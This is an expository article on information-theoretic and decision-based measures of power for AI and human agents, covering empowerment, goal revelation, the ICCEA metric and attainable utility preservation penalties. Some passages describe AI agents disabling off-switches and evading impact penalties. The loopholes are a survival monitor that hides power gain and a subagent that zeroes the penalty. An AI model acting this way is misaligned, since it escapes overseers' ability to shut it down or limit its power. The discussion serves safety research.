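Empowerment = max over probabilities of actions of I(*A*; *S*)

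Engineers call this maximum the channel capacity. It measures the agent's potential influence, even if the agent never acts in the way that achieves it. The probabilities of readings given actions must be causal, as in an experiment where someone sets the action. Otherwise an agent that carries an umbrella whenever rain is forecast would appear to control the rain.

When every action has one definite result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. The first researchers to use the measure tested it in a maze of squares, where the agent could move in four directions or stay put. From a square on open floor, one step can lead to five squares, so empowerment is log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits. From a corner, one step can lead to three, so empowerment is 1.58 bits. For longer horizons, the calculation treats each sequence of actions as a single action.

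An agent's influence counts toward its empowerment only if the agent can sense it. *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (Chen and Prokopenko, 2024) gives the example of a robot that shares a floor with a box. Being able to push the box adds nothing to the robot's empowerment if the robot can't detect where the box is, and being able to see the box adds nothing if the robot can't move it.

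An agent has to use its own world model to calculate its empowerment. Salge and colleagues describe the result as an approximation that a poor model can distort, whereas the agent's actual empowerment depends on its body and the world around it. This is the same distinction as the one between believed power and the two kinds of objective power.

### How empowerment depends on what the agent knows

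The effect of an action usually depends on the state of the world, which the agent may know fully, partly or not at all. Salge and colleagues define a version of empowerment for each case.

State-dependent empowerment is the capacity in one particular state *r*. Averaging it over states, weighted by how often each occurs, gives the average for an agent that always knows the state. If the agent knows only a context *k*, such as "somewhere north of the river", its contextual empowerment uses the probabilities of readings given actions in that context, again averaged over contexts. Context-free empowerment is for an agent that knows nothing about the current state, so it uses probabilities averaged over all states before finding the capacity. The three always come in the same order:

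context-free ≤ contextual ≤ average state-dependent

The reason is Jensen's inequality, as it was for believed power. An agent that can't tell the states apart faces a blend of their channels. Capacity is a convex function of the probabilities that link readings to actions, so the blend's capacity can be lower than the average capacity of the separate channels but not higher.

Suppose the agent at the keypad senses only whether the door is open and must type one of 100 codes. In any given state, one code opens the door and the other 99 don't, so the agent can produce two different readings and its state-dependent empowerment is 1 bit. If the agent has no information about which code is correct, each code has a 1% chance of opening the door. Its choice of code then doesn't affect what it can expect to see, so its context-free empowerment is 0.

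The agent can reach the maximum without knowing everything about the state. If two states give every action the same consequences, the agent doesn't need to tell them apart. At the keypad, it needs to know the code but not the colour of the door. Salge and colleagues describe the smallest context that still achieves the maximum, and suggest that an agent could use it to work out which differences in the world matter to it.

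*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2014) illustrates the extremes with an agent on an endless grid that can move in four directions and senses its position. If it knows where it starts, its four moves lead to four predictable positions, and its empowerment is 2 bits. If it has no idea where it starts, any final position is as likely after one move as after another, and its empowerment is 0.

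The inequality assumes that the agent has the right probabilities for what it doesn't know. If its model is wrong, it can underestimate or overestimate its empowerment. The 2014 paper describes an agent that hasn't explored some region. It treats the results of its actions there as random, so it avoids the region as disempowering, when it would do better to explore it. Conversely, if somebody has cut the keypad's wiring, an agent that thinks it knows the code estimates 1 bit, but its actual empowerment is 0. According to the paper, the theory of empowerment under incomplete models had hardly begun at the time.

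### Two buttons that swap meaning

A smaller example illustrates partial knowledge. An agent has two buttons and a lamp. In state 1, the left button turns the lamp green and the right button turns it red. In state 2, the colors are swapped. Each state occurs half the time.

If the agent knows the state, its two buttons lead to two different colours, and its empowerment is 1 bit. If it doesn't know the state, each button gives green half the time and red half the time, and its empowerment is 0.

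Now give the agent a signal that names the state and is right 90% of the time. Suppose it reads "state 1". Pressing left gives green with probability 0.9, and pressing right gives green with probability 0.1. This is a channel that corrupts one message in ten, and its capacity is 1 − h(0.1), where

h(*e*) = −*e* log₂ *e* − (1 − *e*) log₂ (1 − *e*)

is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event of probability *e*. Since h(0.1) = 0.469, the agent's contextual empowerment is 0.531 bits, between the 0 and 1 of the other two cases, as the inequality requires. A signal that is right nine times in ten thus provides little more than half of the maximum.

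These figures assume a single press. An agent that doesn't know the state can find it out by pressing a button and looking at the lamp, and it then controls the second press completely. The usual calculation leaves this out because it covers only action sequences fixed in advance and uses only the final reading. Every such sequence of two presses ends in green half the time, so empowerment is 0. If the agent can react to what it sees, empowerment is 1 bit. Salge and colleagues expected in 2013 that feedback would make little difference in most situations. Here all of the agent's empowerment comes from feedback, and feedback probably matters a great deal wherever an agent can easily test what its actions do.

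A worse problem appears if we make the signal less reliable than a coin toss:

| How often the signal is right | Empowerment, given the signal | How often an agent that trusts the signal gets the colour it wants |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 bit | 100% |
| 90% | 0.531 bits | 90% |
| 50% | 0 bits | 50% |
| 10% | 0.531 bits | 10% |
| 0% | 1 bit | 0% |

The middle column is symmetric from top to bottom because a signal that is always wrong carries as much information as one that is always right. Anyone who knew it was always wrong could reverse it. Empowerment is the same in both cases, even if the agent would never think to reverse the signal.

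The agent in the last row is sure of the wrong state, so it gets red when it wants green and green when it wants red. Its estimated and actual empowerment are both 1 bit, because the buttons do control the lamp, so neither figure reflects the agent's mistake. If each colour is a goal worth 1 when the agent gets it and 0 otherwise, its believed power is 1, its full-information power is 1 and its effective power is 0.

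### Why relabelling goals leaves the information unchanged

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, prove a general version of this result. They study a robot that assists a human without knowing the human's goal. To find out whether measures of the human's empowerment are informative about the human's chances of success, they compare empowerment with Heitzig and Potham's capability metric, which is built from the probability that the human would reach each possible goal.

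They link the two through a third quantity, which they call goal revelation. It is the mutual information between the human's goal and the series of states that follows, or how many bits somebody watching events would learn about what the human was trying to do. They prove that

floor set by attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ information from the actions taken ≤ empowerment

The last step holds because empowerment is defined as a maximum over all ways of acting. The human's real behaviour is one of those ways, so it can't transmit more information than that maximum. The middle step holds because the goal affects the world only through the human's actions, so what the states reveal about the goal can't exceed the information those actions carry.

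The first step uses Fano's inequality, a standard result that connects the chance of guessing something correctly with the information available about it. Imagine an observer who sees what happened and guesses that the human wanted whatever the human got. If people usually get what they want, the guess is usually right, and a guess can be reliable only if events carry information about the goal. Take *N* equally likely goals, no two of which can be met together, and let *e* be the average probability of missing the goal. In the simplest case, where delays don't matter, the floor is

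log₂ *N* − h(*e*) − *e* × log₂(*N* − 1)

or zero if the human does no better than chance. With two goals and a 90% success rate it is 1 − 0.469 − 0 = 0.531 bits. This is the same figure as for the lamp with a 90% signal, where a failure always looks like a success at the other goal. If failures look different, events reveal more than the floor. In the paper's own example, the human again succeeds 90% of the time, but failures end in a way that says nothing about the goal, and goal revelation is 0.9 bits.

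None of these implications holds in reverse. To show that high empowerment doesn't imply goal revelation, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues consider a robot that can connect the human either to a board of seven switches that affect none of the human's goals, or to controls that lead to four goals. The human has three steps. With the switches, the human can flip one or do nothing at each step, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 histories, or 9 bits of empowerment. With the useful controls, the human can reach one of the four goals at step one, two or three, or reach none, which makes 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximizes the human's empowerment therefore chooses the switches, and the human can't reach any goal. With more switches or more steps, the gap can grow without limit.

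The same defect can arise with a keypad. If the keypad displays the digits typed, the agent can produce 100 different readings, so its empowerment is log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64 bits, whether or not it knows the code and even if the keypad's wires are cut.

High goal revelation doesn't imply success either. Suppose we relabel the goals of a working interface by rewiring it so that each goal swaps with another, and pursuing either one produces the events that pursuing the other used to produce. Goal revelation doesn't change, because each goal still leads to its own distinctive events, and an observer who knows about the rewiring learns just as much from them. But if the human never used to reach a different goal by accident, the human now never reaches the intended one. In the example with a 90% success rate, goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits, while the success rate and the floor both drop to zero. So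 no quantity that ignores which goal is which can guarantee any level of success.

The agent that is sure of the wrong lamp state is in the same position, except that the mistake is in its beliefs and not in the wiring. The theorems don't cover this case, because they assume that everyone involved sees the full state, but the result for a single press is easy to check by hand. The agent gets red when it wants green and green when it wants red, so someone who knows of its error can always read its goal from the lamp. Goal revelation is therefore 1 bit, although the agent never succeeds.

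The floor has a limit of its own, since it requires goals that can't be met together. For overlapping goals, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive a second floor from two figures that a developer could collect from usage logs. One is *P*, how often people meet the goal they pursue. The other is *K*, the average number of goals that a session meets, intended or not. If there are *N* goals, then *q* = *K*/*N* is the success rate to expect by chance, and goal revelation is at least

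*P* log₂(*P*/*q*) + (1 − *P*) log₂((1 − *P*)/(1 − *q*))

Suppose the agent at the keypad has four goals, and opening the door meets all of them. Then *P* = 1, *q* = 1 and the floor is 0 bits. The agent always succeeds, but its behavior reveals nothing about its goal because it does the same thing whichever goal it has. For the agent with the mistaken lamp state, *P* = 0, *q* = 1/2 and the floor is 1 bit. A developer who used the floor to monitor how much power users retain would therefore first have to check whether *P* is above or below *q*. The authors recommend the floor only for monitoring, since a system rewarded for a measurement has a reason to corrupt it.

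Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared the measures in 1,000 random environments, which were not designed to make them disagree. Each had 50 states, eight actions and five goals. The chain of inequalities held in all 50,000 states. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state in 57.8% of environments, and goal revelation and the floor did so in 41.8%. Two random choices among 50 states would agree only 2% of the time, so the paper's comparison to a coin flip seems harsh. But the test was easy. There were no useless switches, because every outcome was a possible goal, and nothing was mislabelled, because the simulated human always knew what each action did.

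Attainment is at the bottom of the chain. If no two goals can be met together, a high success rate guarantees a minimum for every quantity above it, but none of those quantities guarantees any success. To calculate the success rate, the robot needs a model of how the human would pursue each goal, including goals the human doesn't have. The guarantee therefore applies to the modelled human, and it holds for the real one only as far as the model is accurate.

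## Power measured by what a limited decision-maker would do

Measuring people's power by the best plan open to them gives odd answers when nobody could find that plan. Alexander Turner (TurnTrout on LessWrong) gave an example in a June 2020 talk on power as easily exploitable opportunities. Suppose a dozen soldiers are about to shoot you. You have almost no power in the ordinary sense, but your average optimal value, the quantity behind Turner's POWER measure, is probably still high, because human brains are not secure systems and some strange series of twitches might incapacitate everyone who saw it. For almost any goal, the optimal policy would be to make those movements first and then pursue the goal.

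Commenters on the transcript disagreed about whether such movements exist, and one cited epilepsy as a reason to think they do. Turner's point doesn't depend on the answer, because a combination lock raises the same problem.

Turner's solution was to ask how well *you* could achieve many goals, and not how well a perfect planner could in your place. Fix a learning algorithm, say one about as capable as a human. Give it everything you have observed so far, together with a goal, and it returns a policy. Your power is how well those policies do, averaged over many goals:

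Power of algorithm A after history *h* = average over goals *g* of the value for *g* of the policy A(*h*, *g*)

The twitches no longer count, because the algorithm wouldn't find them. Turner added that this makes sense of power even in a universe where everyone has only one possible course of action, because we can still ask what the same algorithm would have done with a different goal.

### Scoring the best plan the agent knows

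Turner and colleagues formalize this idea by proposing to score the policy that an agent would actually choose. Their function *pol* takes a goal and returns, informally, the best policy the agent knows about.

In one example, an agent starts between two rooms and has 10^(10^10) possible actions. Half of the actions lead to the left room and half to the right. In the left room, half lead to final state 1 and half to final state 2. In the right room, one action leads to state 3, one to state 4, and all the others to state 5. An agent that explores at random soon learns how to reach states 1, 2 and 5, but it will almost certainly never find the actions that lead to states 3 or 4.

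If each state's reward is uniform between 0 and 1 and the agent is perfectly patient, its power is:

| What the agent knows | At the start | In the left room | In the right room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, so it acts at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| How to reach states 1, 2 and 5 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Everything | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 |

A fully informed agent gains more power by going right, but the agent that has explored for a while gains more by going left. A measure that assumes optimal play would rank the two rooms in the wrong order for that agent.

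### Which plans can an agent find?

Ben Pace, who was at the talk, said that much depended on the notion of an attainable policy. Pace had no good way to say which solutions a human can find, and saw the same difficulty with AI systems. Pace didn't know how to measure when an AI becomes able to find plans that would give it much more control. Turner suggested limiting the algorithm's history or stopping its search after a certain time, but had no clean answer.

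Effective power can depend heavily on the limits assumed for the agent's time and computing power. Suppose a note beside the keypad says that the code is the last two digits of 7^83. An agent that stops thinking at once can only guess, so its effective power is 0.208. An agent that thinks a little longer notices that the last two digits of the powers of 7 repeat (07, 49, 43, 01), types 43, and has an effective power of 1. For an existing AI agent, the natural limits are its actual time and computing power, but the agent can change them if it can buy more computing power.

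*General agents contain world models* (2025) describes a limited agent by its results, without saying how it searches. Its bounded agent has a failure rate δ and a maximum goal depth, which is roughly how many sub-goals the agent can string together. For every goal up to that depth, δ limits how far the agent's chance of success can fall below an optimal agent's. This avoids listing the plans the agent can find, but it only guarantees a minimum level of performance, and limiting an agent's power requires knowing the most it could do.

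Daniel Filan objected that a learning algorithm takes a goal as an input, but the trained agent it produces often doesn't. His example was an agent trained to play Atari games. It may have a goal somewhere in its neural network, and changing some bits might change that goal, but we can't simply give it a new one. Turner replied that the split between algorithm and goal is a useful abstraction for understanding what people mean by power, even if it isn't literally true of people. Anyone implementing the measure for a real agent would have to worry about the problem. It seems less serious for a language model that takes instructions in words, since we can type in another goal and see what it does.

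### An agent that predicts itself

One commenter on the talk suggested a penalty of this kind. According to the commenter, existing proposals penalize an action by how well a perfect maximizer would achieve many goals if it took the agent's place afterwards. Using the agent instead of the maximizer creates a loop, because the agent's behavior depends on the penalty and vice versa. The commenter proposed breaking the loop by using how well the agent expects it would pursue each goal. This is close to believed power, except that the agent may expect itself to choose badly.

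The commenter imagined a button that makes whoever presses it omnipotent. Suppose omnipotence is worth 100 for every goal, the button is ten steps away, and γ = 0.99. As with the off-switch earlier, measuring power with a maximizer gives the first step only a small penalty. The step raises the measured power from 89.5 to 90.4, because the maximizer would go to the button either way.

An agent that predicts its own behaviour would see a much bigger change. If it normally expects the penalty to keep it away from the button, it might estimate its power at 10. Once it has taken a step towards the button, it should expect to take the others too, so its estimate rises to about 90 and the penalty for the first step is about 80. The commenter saw a loophole. If the button lies on the way to the agent's task, the step isn't evidence of the agent's intentions, and the agent can go on expecting the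 penalty to restrain it.

### A power metric for people

Heitzig and Potham (2025) replace Turner's unspecified algorithm with an explicit model of how a person decides. Their metric, "informationally and cognitively constrained effective autonomous" (ICCEA) power, is roughly the number of goals a person can choose to reach, given what they know, how well they reason and what others do. A robot uses the metric to increase that person's power.

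A goal here is a set of states that the person might want to bring about, so the value of a plan is simply its probability of success, apart from any discount for delay. The robot doesn't know the person's actual goal and doesn't try to guess it. It does the following for every possible goal:

1. It calculates a guiding value, Vᵐ, which is how promising the situation looks to a cautious person with that goal, and does the same for each action. The person has fixed expectations about other people and assumes that the robot will do the worst thing it hasn't committed itself not to do.
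2. It predicts the person's choices. With some probability the person acts out of habit. Otherwise the person chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(β × guiding value). At β = 0 the choice is random, and at a very high β the person almost always takes the action that looks best.
3. It calculates an attained value, Vᵉ, which is the probability that these choices reach the goal when the robot does what it really plans to do and other people act as the robot expects.

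The robot then combines the attained values:

Power = log₂ of the sum over goals *g* of Vᵉ(*g*)^ζ

The guiding values affect this sum only through the person's choices.

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1 so that reliable control counts for more. Suppose a person can choose between two certain outcomes, each of which meets a different goal. With ζ = 2 the sum is 1² + 1² = 2, and the person has 1 bit of power. Suppose instead that the choice is between two coin tosses, and each of the four possible results meets a different goal. Each goal is then reachable with probability 1/2, so the sum is 4 × (1/2)² = 1, and the person has 0 bits. With ζ = 1 both sums would be 2, and the robot would have no reason to make the outcomes more certain.

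An example from the paper's supplement, slightly simplified here, shows how the two values come apart. A person wants the robot to do either task A or task B, and must press one of two buttons. The robot can ignore the buttons and do A. It can secretly decide which button means which task. Or it can label the buttons and commit itself to the labels. With ζ = 2 and no discount for delay, the results are:

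| What the robot does | Guiding value of the better button | Attained value for A and for B | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does A without asking | None | 1 and 0 | 0 bits |
| Leaves the buttons unlabelled | 0 | 1/2 and 1/2 | −1 bit |
| Labels them, and the person never slips | 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 bit |
| Labels them, and the person slips one time in ten | 1 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.70 bits |

When the buttons have no labels, the cautious person expects either one to lead to the wrong task, so presses one at random and succeeds half the time. Someone who knew the robot's plan would always succeed. The person's believed, effective and full-information chances of success are therefore 0, 1/2 and 1. If the person expected an average robot rather than the worst one, both buttons would have a guiding value of 1/2, but the person would still choose at random and the metric would still give −1 bit.

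One drawback of leaving out the guiding values is that the metric puts no value on people's beliefs being true. Heitzig and Potham therefore expect that a robot might sometimes mislead people about how others will behave, if that helped the people it misled reach their goals.

The model of human error also limits how many options the robot should offer. Suppose each option reaches a different goal, β = 3 and ζ = 2. With 19 options, the person picks the intended one 53% of the time and has 2.40 bits of power. With 100 options, these figures fall to 17% and 1.51 bits. Empowerment, which ignores mistakes, would rise from 4.25 bits to 6.64.

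Heitzig and Potham also tested the metric in a small grid world, where a locked door separated a simulated person from part of the grid. In all five training runs the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, although nobody had told it where the person wanted to go.

Predicting a limited decision-maker can be circular, much like the self-predicting agent's penalty. In another example from the supplement, a person can stay in a good state and collect 1 at every step, or leave permanently and get nothing. Staying is worth more to someone who expects to keep staying, and the more it is worth, the more reliably the person stays. With γ = 0.99 and β = 0.25, the equations have three solutions, in which the person stays with a probability of about 69%, 89% or almost 100% at each step, and the state is worth about 2, 7 or 100 respectively. All three are consistent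 predictions of the same person, so the model alone doesn't determine how much the person can achieve.

### The 2026 version

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) takes as given a model of human behaviour that supplies the probability of every action for each goal and state. The cautious person with habits and a parameter β now appears only as an example in an appendix. The robot now needs only one value for each goal, the capability C, which is 1 if the person has reached the goal, 0 if the game has ended without it, and otherwise γ times the expected C of the next state. Once the behaviour is fixed, C has only one solution, but whoever supplies the behaviour model must still specify how the person decides.

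The formula for power hardly changes. It is still log₂ of the sum of C^ζ, but Heitzig and Potham now derive it from axioms:

- If it doesn't matter which goal is which, and each goal counts independently of the others, power must depend on a sum with one term for each goal.
- If delaying everything equally never changes which of two situations gives more power, each term must be a power of the capability, C^ζ.
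- If shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one counts as a gain, ζ must be greater than 1. With ζ = 2, a shift from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.4 raises the sum from 0.50 to 0.52.
- If a person plays two unrelated games at once, the chances of reaching a goal in both multiply, and so do the sums. Power then adds up across the games only if it is a logarithm.

The axioms allow other definitions of C, and Heitzig and Potham call the discounted probability a pragmatic choice. They prefer ζ = 2 because of a symmetry that also appears in the button example. With two goals, a person who can choose either has 1 bit of power, a person who gets the same outcome whatever they do has 0 bits, and a person whose outcome a coin toss decides has −1 bit.

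Both papers calculate how many times a robot should ask for confirmation if a person gives the wrong command 10% of the time and γ = 0.99. Contradictory answers restart the process. In the 2026 version, the robot's capability is 0.891 if it obeys immediately, 0.964 if it asks once and 0.958 if it asks twice, so it should ask once. The 2025 paper concluded that it should ask twice, because its calculation left out the delay in the first round.

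The result also depends on which goals go into the sum. After Turner's talk, a listener who posts as habryka pointed out that averaging over goals requires weighting them, and that with enough strange goals, such as wanting to be shut off, power-seeking would disappear. Turner's answer was to treat all states alike, which works in a finite world. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge a related distortion that arises because some goals are much broader than others and some come in many more variations. One of their remedies is to make each single state a goal.

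### From people to AI agents

Suppose we put an AI agent in the person's place and its designer in the robot's. For each auxiliary goal, the designer predicts what the agent would do, given its beliefs and limits, and then calculates what that would achieve in the real world. The agent's effective power is the average of these results over the goals. Heitzig and Potham apply the construction only to people, so extending it to an AI agent is an inference, but Turner and colleagues' *pol* has the same structure and describes an AI agent.

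In the first keypad table, the believed-power column holds the guiding values and the effective-power column holds the attained values.

Several parts of the human metric would have to change, though. Heitzig and Potham deliberately assume a cautious person, to give the robot a reason to make commitments, and they say this isn't meant to be realistic. Making the same assumption about an AI agent could understate its power. In the example of the keypad with the alarm, a wrong code leaves the agent with 0 and walking away leaves it with 0.2. An agent that is 90% sure it has the right code expects 0.9 from trying, so it types the code, which is correct, and gets 1. A designer who modelled the agent as expecting the worst would predict that it walks away and put its effective power at 0.2.

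The metric also has to allow for false beliefs about the state of the world. The 2025 supplement includes a version for people who can't see the whole state, but it uses the same probabilities over states to predict a person's choice and to score the result. That version can therefore represent someone who doesn't know a code, but not someone who is systematically wrong about it. To measure effective power, the designer would have to score the result using the true state.

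Measuring effective power requires an assessor who knows something the agent doesn't. An agent that assessed itself would use the same beliefs to choose a plan and to score it, so the result would be its believed power, apart from the effect of any slips it expected to make.

A penalty should probably also use ζ = 1. A higher ζ favors reliable control, which makes sense when the robot is trying to raise people's power, but in a penalty it would give too little weight to goals the agent is unlikely to reach. With ζ = 2, an agent with a 10% chance of reaching each of 100 goals would have a sum of 100 × 0.1² = 1, the same as an agent certain to reach one goal and unable to reach any other. With ζ = 1, the first agent's sum would be 10.

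Above all, the designer, like the robot, needs a model of how the agent decides, even for goals it has never had. If the agent accepts new goals, the designer can give it some in a simulation and watch what it does. If it doesn't, Filan's objection applies, and the designer has to guess. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest refining the model of a person through interaction and bounding its error, and a designer could try the same with an agent. Without such a bound, the estimate of the agent's power can be badly wrong. A designer who thinks the agent at the keypad has no information about the code will put its effective power at 0.208, but if the agent has seen someone type the code, its effective power is 1.

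## Penalizing the power the agent believes it has

Unlike effective power, believed power needs no outside assessor, because the agent can calculate it from its own model of the world. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) targets believed power. Its formulas use Q∗, which assumes full information, but in practice the agent's own estimates replace it.

### Where the estimates come from

Turner's first version, from 2018, explicitly defines attainable utility using the agent's own model. The model gives the probability of each next observation, given everything the agent has done and seen so far. The agent's attainable utility for a goal is the highest expected score it can find in that model over a fixed number of steps. Each goal is a scoring rule for the agent's actions and observations, and the score is 0 if somebody has switched the agent off.

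In one of Turner's examples, an agent stands on the leftmost of three squares and wants to stay there. The agent has three auxiliary goals, one for being on each square. It thinks a person is 95% likely to switch it off unless it disables the switch first, so disabling the switch raises all three attainable utilities by 0.95. Turner divides the average change, also 0.95, by the impact of a small reference action, such as making one paperclip, which is 0.5 in the example. The scaled penalty is 1.9, and since no goal is worth more than 1, the agent leaves the switch alone.

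If the agent thinks shutdown is only 0.1% likely, the scaled penalty for disabling the switch is 0.002. Only the agent's belief differs between the two cases. If the person then reaches for the switch, the agent becomes almost sure of shutdown, and the penalty goes back up to about 1.9.

The 2019 version replaced the explicit model with learning. After each step from state *s* to state *s*′, the agent updates its stored Q-value for that step under every auxiliary goal. For each goal, it adds the auxiliary reward it would have received to γ times the best Q-value it has stored for *s*′, then moves the stored value for the step towards that total. Turner and colleagues prove that if the agent never stops trying every action, the stored values approach Q∗, so the penalty approaches its true value too. If each stored value is off by at most *e*, a penalty summed over *n* goals is off by at most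 2*ne*. Believed and full-information power therefore agree after unlimited practice in a world the agent can see completely. Before that, the penalty depends on whatever values the agent has stored.

Nayebi defines the penalty using the agent's own beliefs. It averages the absolute change in each auxiliary goal's expected value between the agent's current belief state and the one it predicts after acting. One of these goals can be a working off-switch. If the agent thinks the switch works with probability 0.9 and expects an action to reduce that to 0.6, the difference is 0.3. If the action breaks the switch in a way that the agent's model doesn't include, the agent still predicts 0.9, and the difference is 0. Nayebi's theorem for a single decision therefore guarantees that the agent preserves the *predicted* chance of a successful shutdown. The paper contains proofs but no experiments.

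### Five small worlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five grid worlds, each of which encouraged one kind of bad behavior. The agent could move in four directions or wait, and a run lasted at most 20 steps. It earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square in four of the worlds and for pushing a vase off a conveyor belt in the fifth. If the agent caused the bad side effect, the researchers took 2 off its performance score, a deduction the agent never saw.

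In the crate world, a short route permanently wedged a crate into a corner. In the second world, a person paced across the route. In the third, the agent shut down after two steps unless it disabled its off-switch. The vase world tested whether the agent put the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward, and the pallet world tested whether it stopped a pallet that was on its way to somebody. In each trial, the agent had 30 random auxiliary goals. It moved at random for the first 4,000 of its 6,000 practice episodes, and one time in five during the rest.

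| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Fails | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| AUP, looking several steps ahead | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| AUP, looking one step ahead | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| AUP, decreases only | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Passes |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
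| AUP, compared with the starting state | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Krakovna's earlier penalty | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |

The auxiliary goals were random, and in the crate world as few as five were enough. Turner and colleagues take this as a sign that the values of different goals tend to rise and fall together, so protecting a few random goals usually protects the one people care about.

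However, these results provide little evidence about what happens when an agent is wrong about its power. The agents' beliefs about what they could do were close to the truth, because each world had only a few dozen states and the agents that looked ahead had perfect models. The only sign of trouble was that performance in the crate world got worse as γ approached 1, because values that depend on the distant future take longer to learn.

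### From random goals to the agent's own reward

In 2020 Turner reworked the formula for much more capable agents, which might look for ways to gain power while keeping the measured penalty low. To simplify the argument, Turner assumed an agent that can compute optimal plans instantly. Under that assumption, the penalty still uses the agent's own estimate of its power, which is as good as the agent's model of the world.

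The first candidate has a single auxiliary goal, survival, which gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is on. The agent estimates how long it could stay on if it tried. This seems a good proxy for power, since money, copies of itself and control over its surroundings would all help it stay on. But the agent could build a machine that monitors its behavior and, whenever it starts to pursue survival for its own sake, limits it to the chances of survival it had before. Its estimate of how long it could survive would then correctly stay the same, while it gained as much power as it liked for its actual task.

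Turner's remedy was to use the task reward R as the auxiliary goal. An agent with a badly chosen reward seeks power to collect more of that reward, and with R as the auxiliary goal, the penalty rises as the agent gets better at collecting R. The agent also can't gain by getting better only at collecting the penalized reward. That reward is R minus the penalty, so the most the agent could collect of it never exceeds the most it could collect of R.

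With this change, the agent probably also estimates its prospects more accurately, because it practices its own task and has never pursued the 30 other goals. But it still has to estimate what it could achieve by pursuing R without restraint, which the penalty is meant to prevent.

With R in the penalty, however, the agent is penalized for ordinary success. Q includes the reward for the current step, so if a robot earned 1 for delivering a box, its Q-value for that action would rise by about 1. Turner therefore dropped the immediate reward and compared only the expected values of the states that follow. This removes the only part of Q that the agent can check immediately, leaving only forecasts to compare. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, pointed out that the change is safe only if maximizing the reward at each individual step is safe.

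Two more changes gave the final form. Turner divided by the cost of waiting one step, V(*s*) − Q(*s*, ∅), so that the penalty wouldn't fade as the agent became more powerful. And since an agent that wants R has no reason to throw its abilities away, Turner stopped penalizing decreases:

Penalty = λ × max(0, expected V(*s*′) after acting − expected V(*s*″) after waiting) / (V(*s*) − Q(*s*, ∅))

Turner tried this in the off-switch world. With the one-step version from 2019, the agent disables the switch and finishes the level whenever λ is at most 1. With the final version, it does so only when λ is at most 0.125.

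The algebra suggests where that number comes from. On any step of the agent's best route that earns no reward, V(*s*) is γ times the expected V(*s*′), and Q(*s*, ∅) is γ times the expected V(*s*″). The fraction comes to 1/γ, so the penalty for the step is about λ, however much or little the step adds to the agent's power. The last step, onto the goal square, has no penalty because the agent's attainable utility falls to zero when the level ends. The total penalty for a route with eight unrewarded steps is about 8λ, which is less than the reward of 1 only if λ is below 1/8.

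So the threshold probably reflects the length of the route more than anything special about the switch. Disabling the switch at the last possible moment incurs a penalty of about λ, the same as an ordinary step towards the goal. λ would have to be below about 0.01 for the agent to complete a harmless errand of 100 unrewarded steps, and at that setting the agent would disable its switch too.

The final version also has a loophole that doesn't depend on any mistaken belief. Stuart Armstrong, who has long studied such penalties, imagined an agent that builds a second agent. If the second agent is ready on time, it will restrain the first for a turn and then maximize R. If it is ready a turn late, it will maximize R immediately. Either way, it starts maximizing R at the same time, so at every point in the construction, continuing and pausing have the same expected value, and the penalty is zero.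 Once the second agent exists, it can keep restricting what the first can do so that acting and waiting always have the same expected value.

### Tests with learned estimates

The grid worlds were small enough to store values in a table. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved to SafeLife, a set of games with billions of possible states. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbors, so the effects of one careless move can spread chaotically. The agent earns rewards for building or removing certain patterns. The reward ignores green cells, and side effects are the differences between those cells and how they would have developed without the agent.

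The agent had only one auxiliary goal. It first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and the researchers used what it saw to train a network that compresses each view of the game into a single number, which became the auxiliary reward. They trained a second network for a million steps to learn Q-values for this reward, then froze it. For the last 3.9 million steps, they trained a new policy on the task reward minus the penalty. The paper calls the learned Q-function a "stand-in" for the optimal one.

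| Task | Side effects, as a share of an unpenalized agent's | Reward, compared with an unpenalized agent |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |

The penalty reduced side effects in a large, chaotic world, and in two of the four tasks the agent also earned a higher reward. But the quality of the estimate mattered. Turner and colleagues were surprised that four or eight auxiliary goals did worse than one. Goals built from a richer description of the game were harder to learn, and they suspect that the Q-values for those goals were poor. They also note that nobody had yet tested AUP where the agent sees only part of the state, which is where false beliefs would matter most.

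*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer test in grid worlds based on a Chinese story, in which the young Sima Guang smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent earns 1 for reaching a goal and loses 0.01 per step, and smashing vats can shorten the route. Its penalty is the average loss in Q-value across random goals, compared with doing nothing. In the basic level, the agent left 3.8% of the vats intact without the penalty and 99.5% with it.

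The penalty made the agent worse at rescuing people, which people would care about more. When the vat on the route had a person inside, the unpenalized agent smashed it as a shortcut and so rescued the person 98.7% of the time. The penalized agent left 99.7% of the vats intact and rescued the person 0.3% of the time. Tong and colleagues then added a second term, which applies the agent's own Q-values to the trapped person's position and rewards improvements there. The rescue rate rose to 99.8%.

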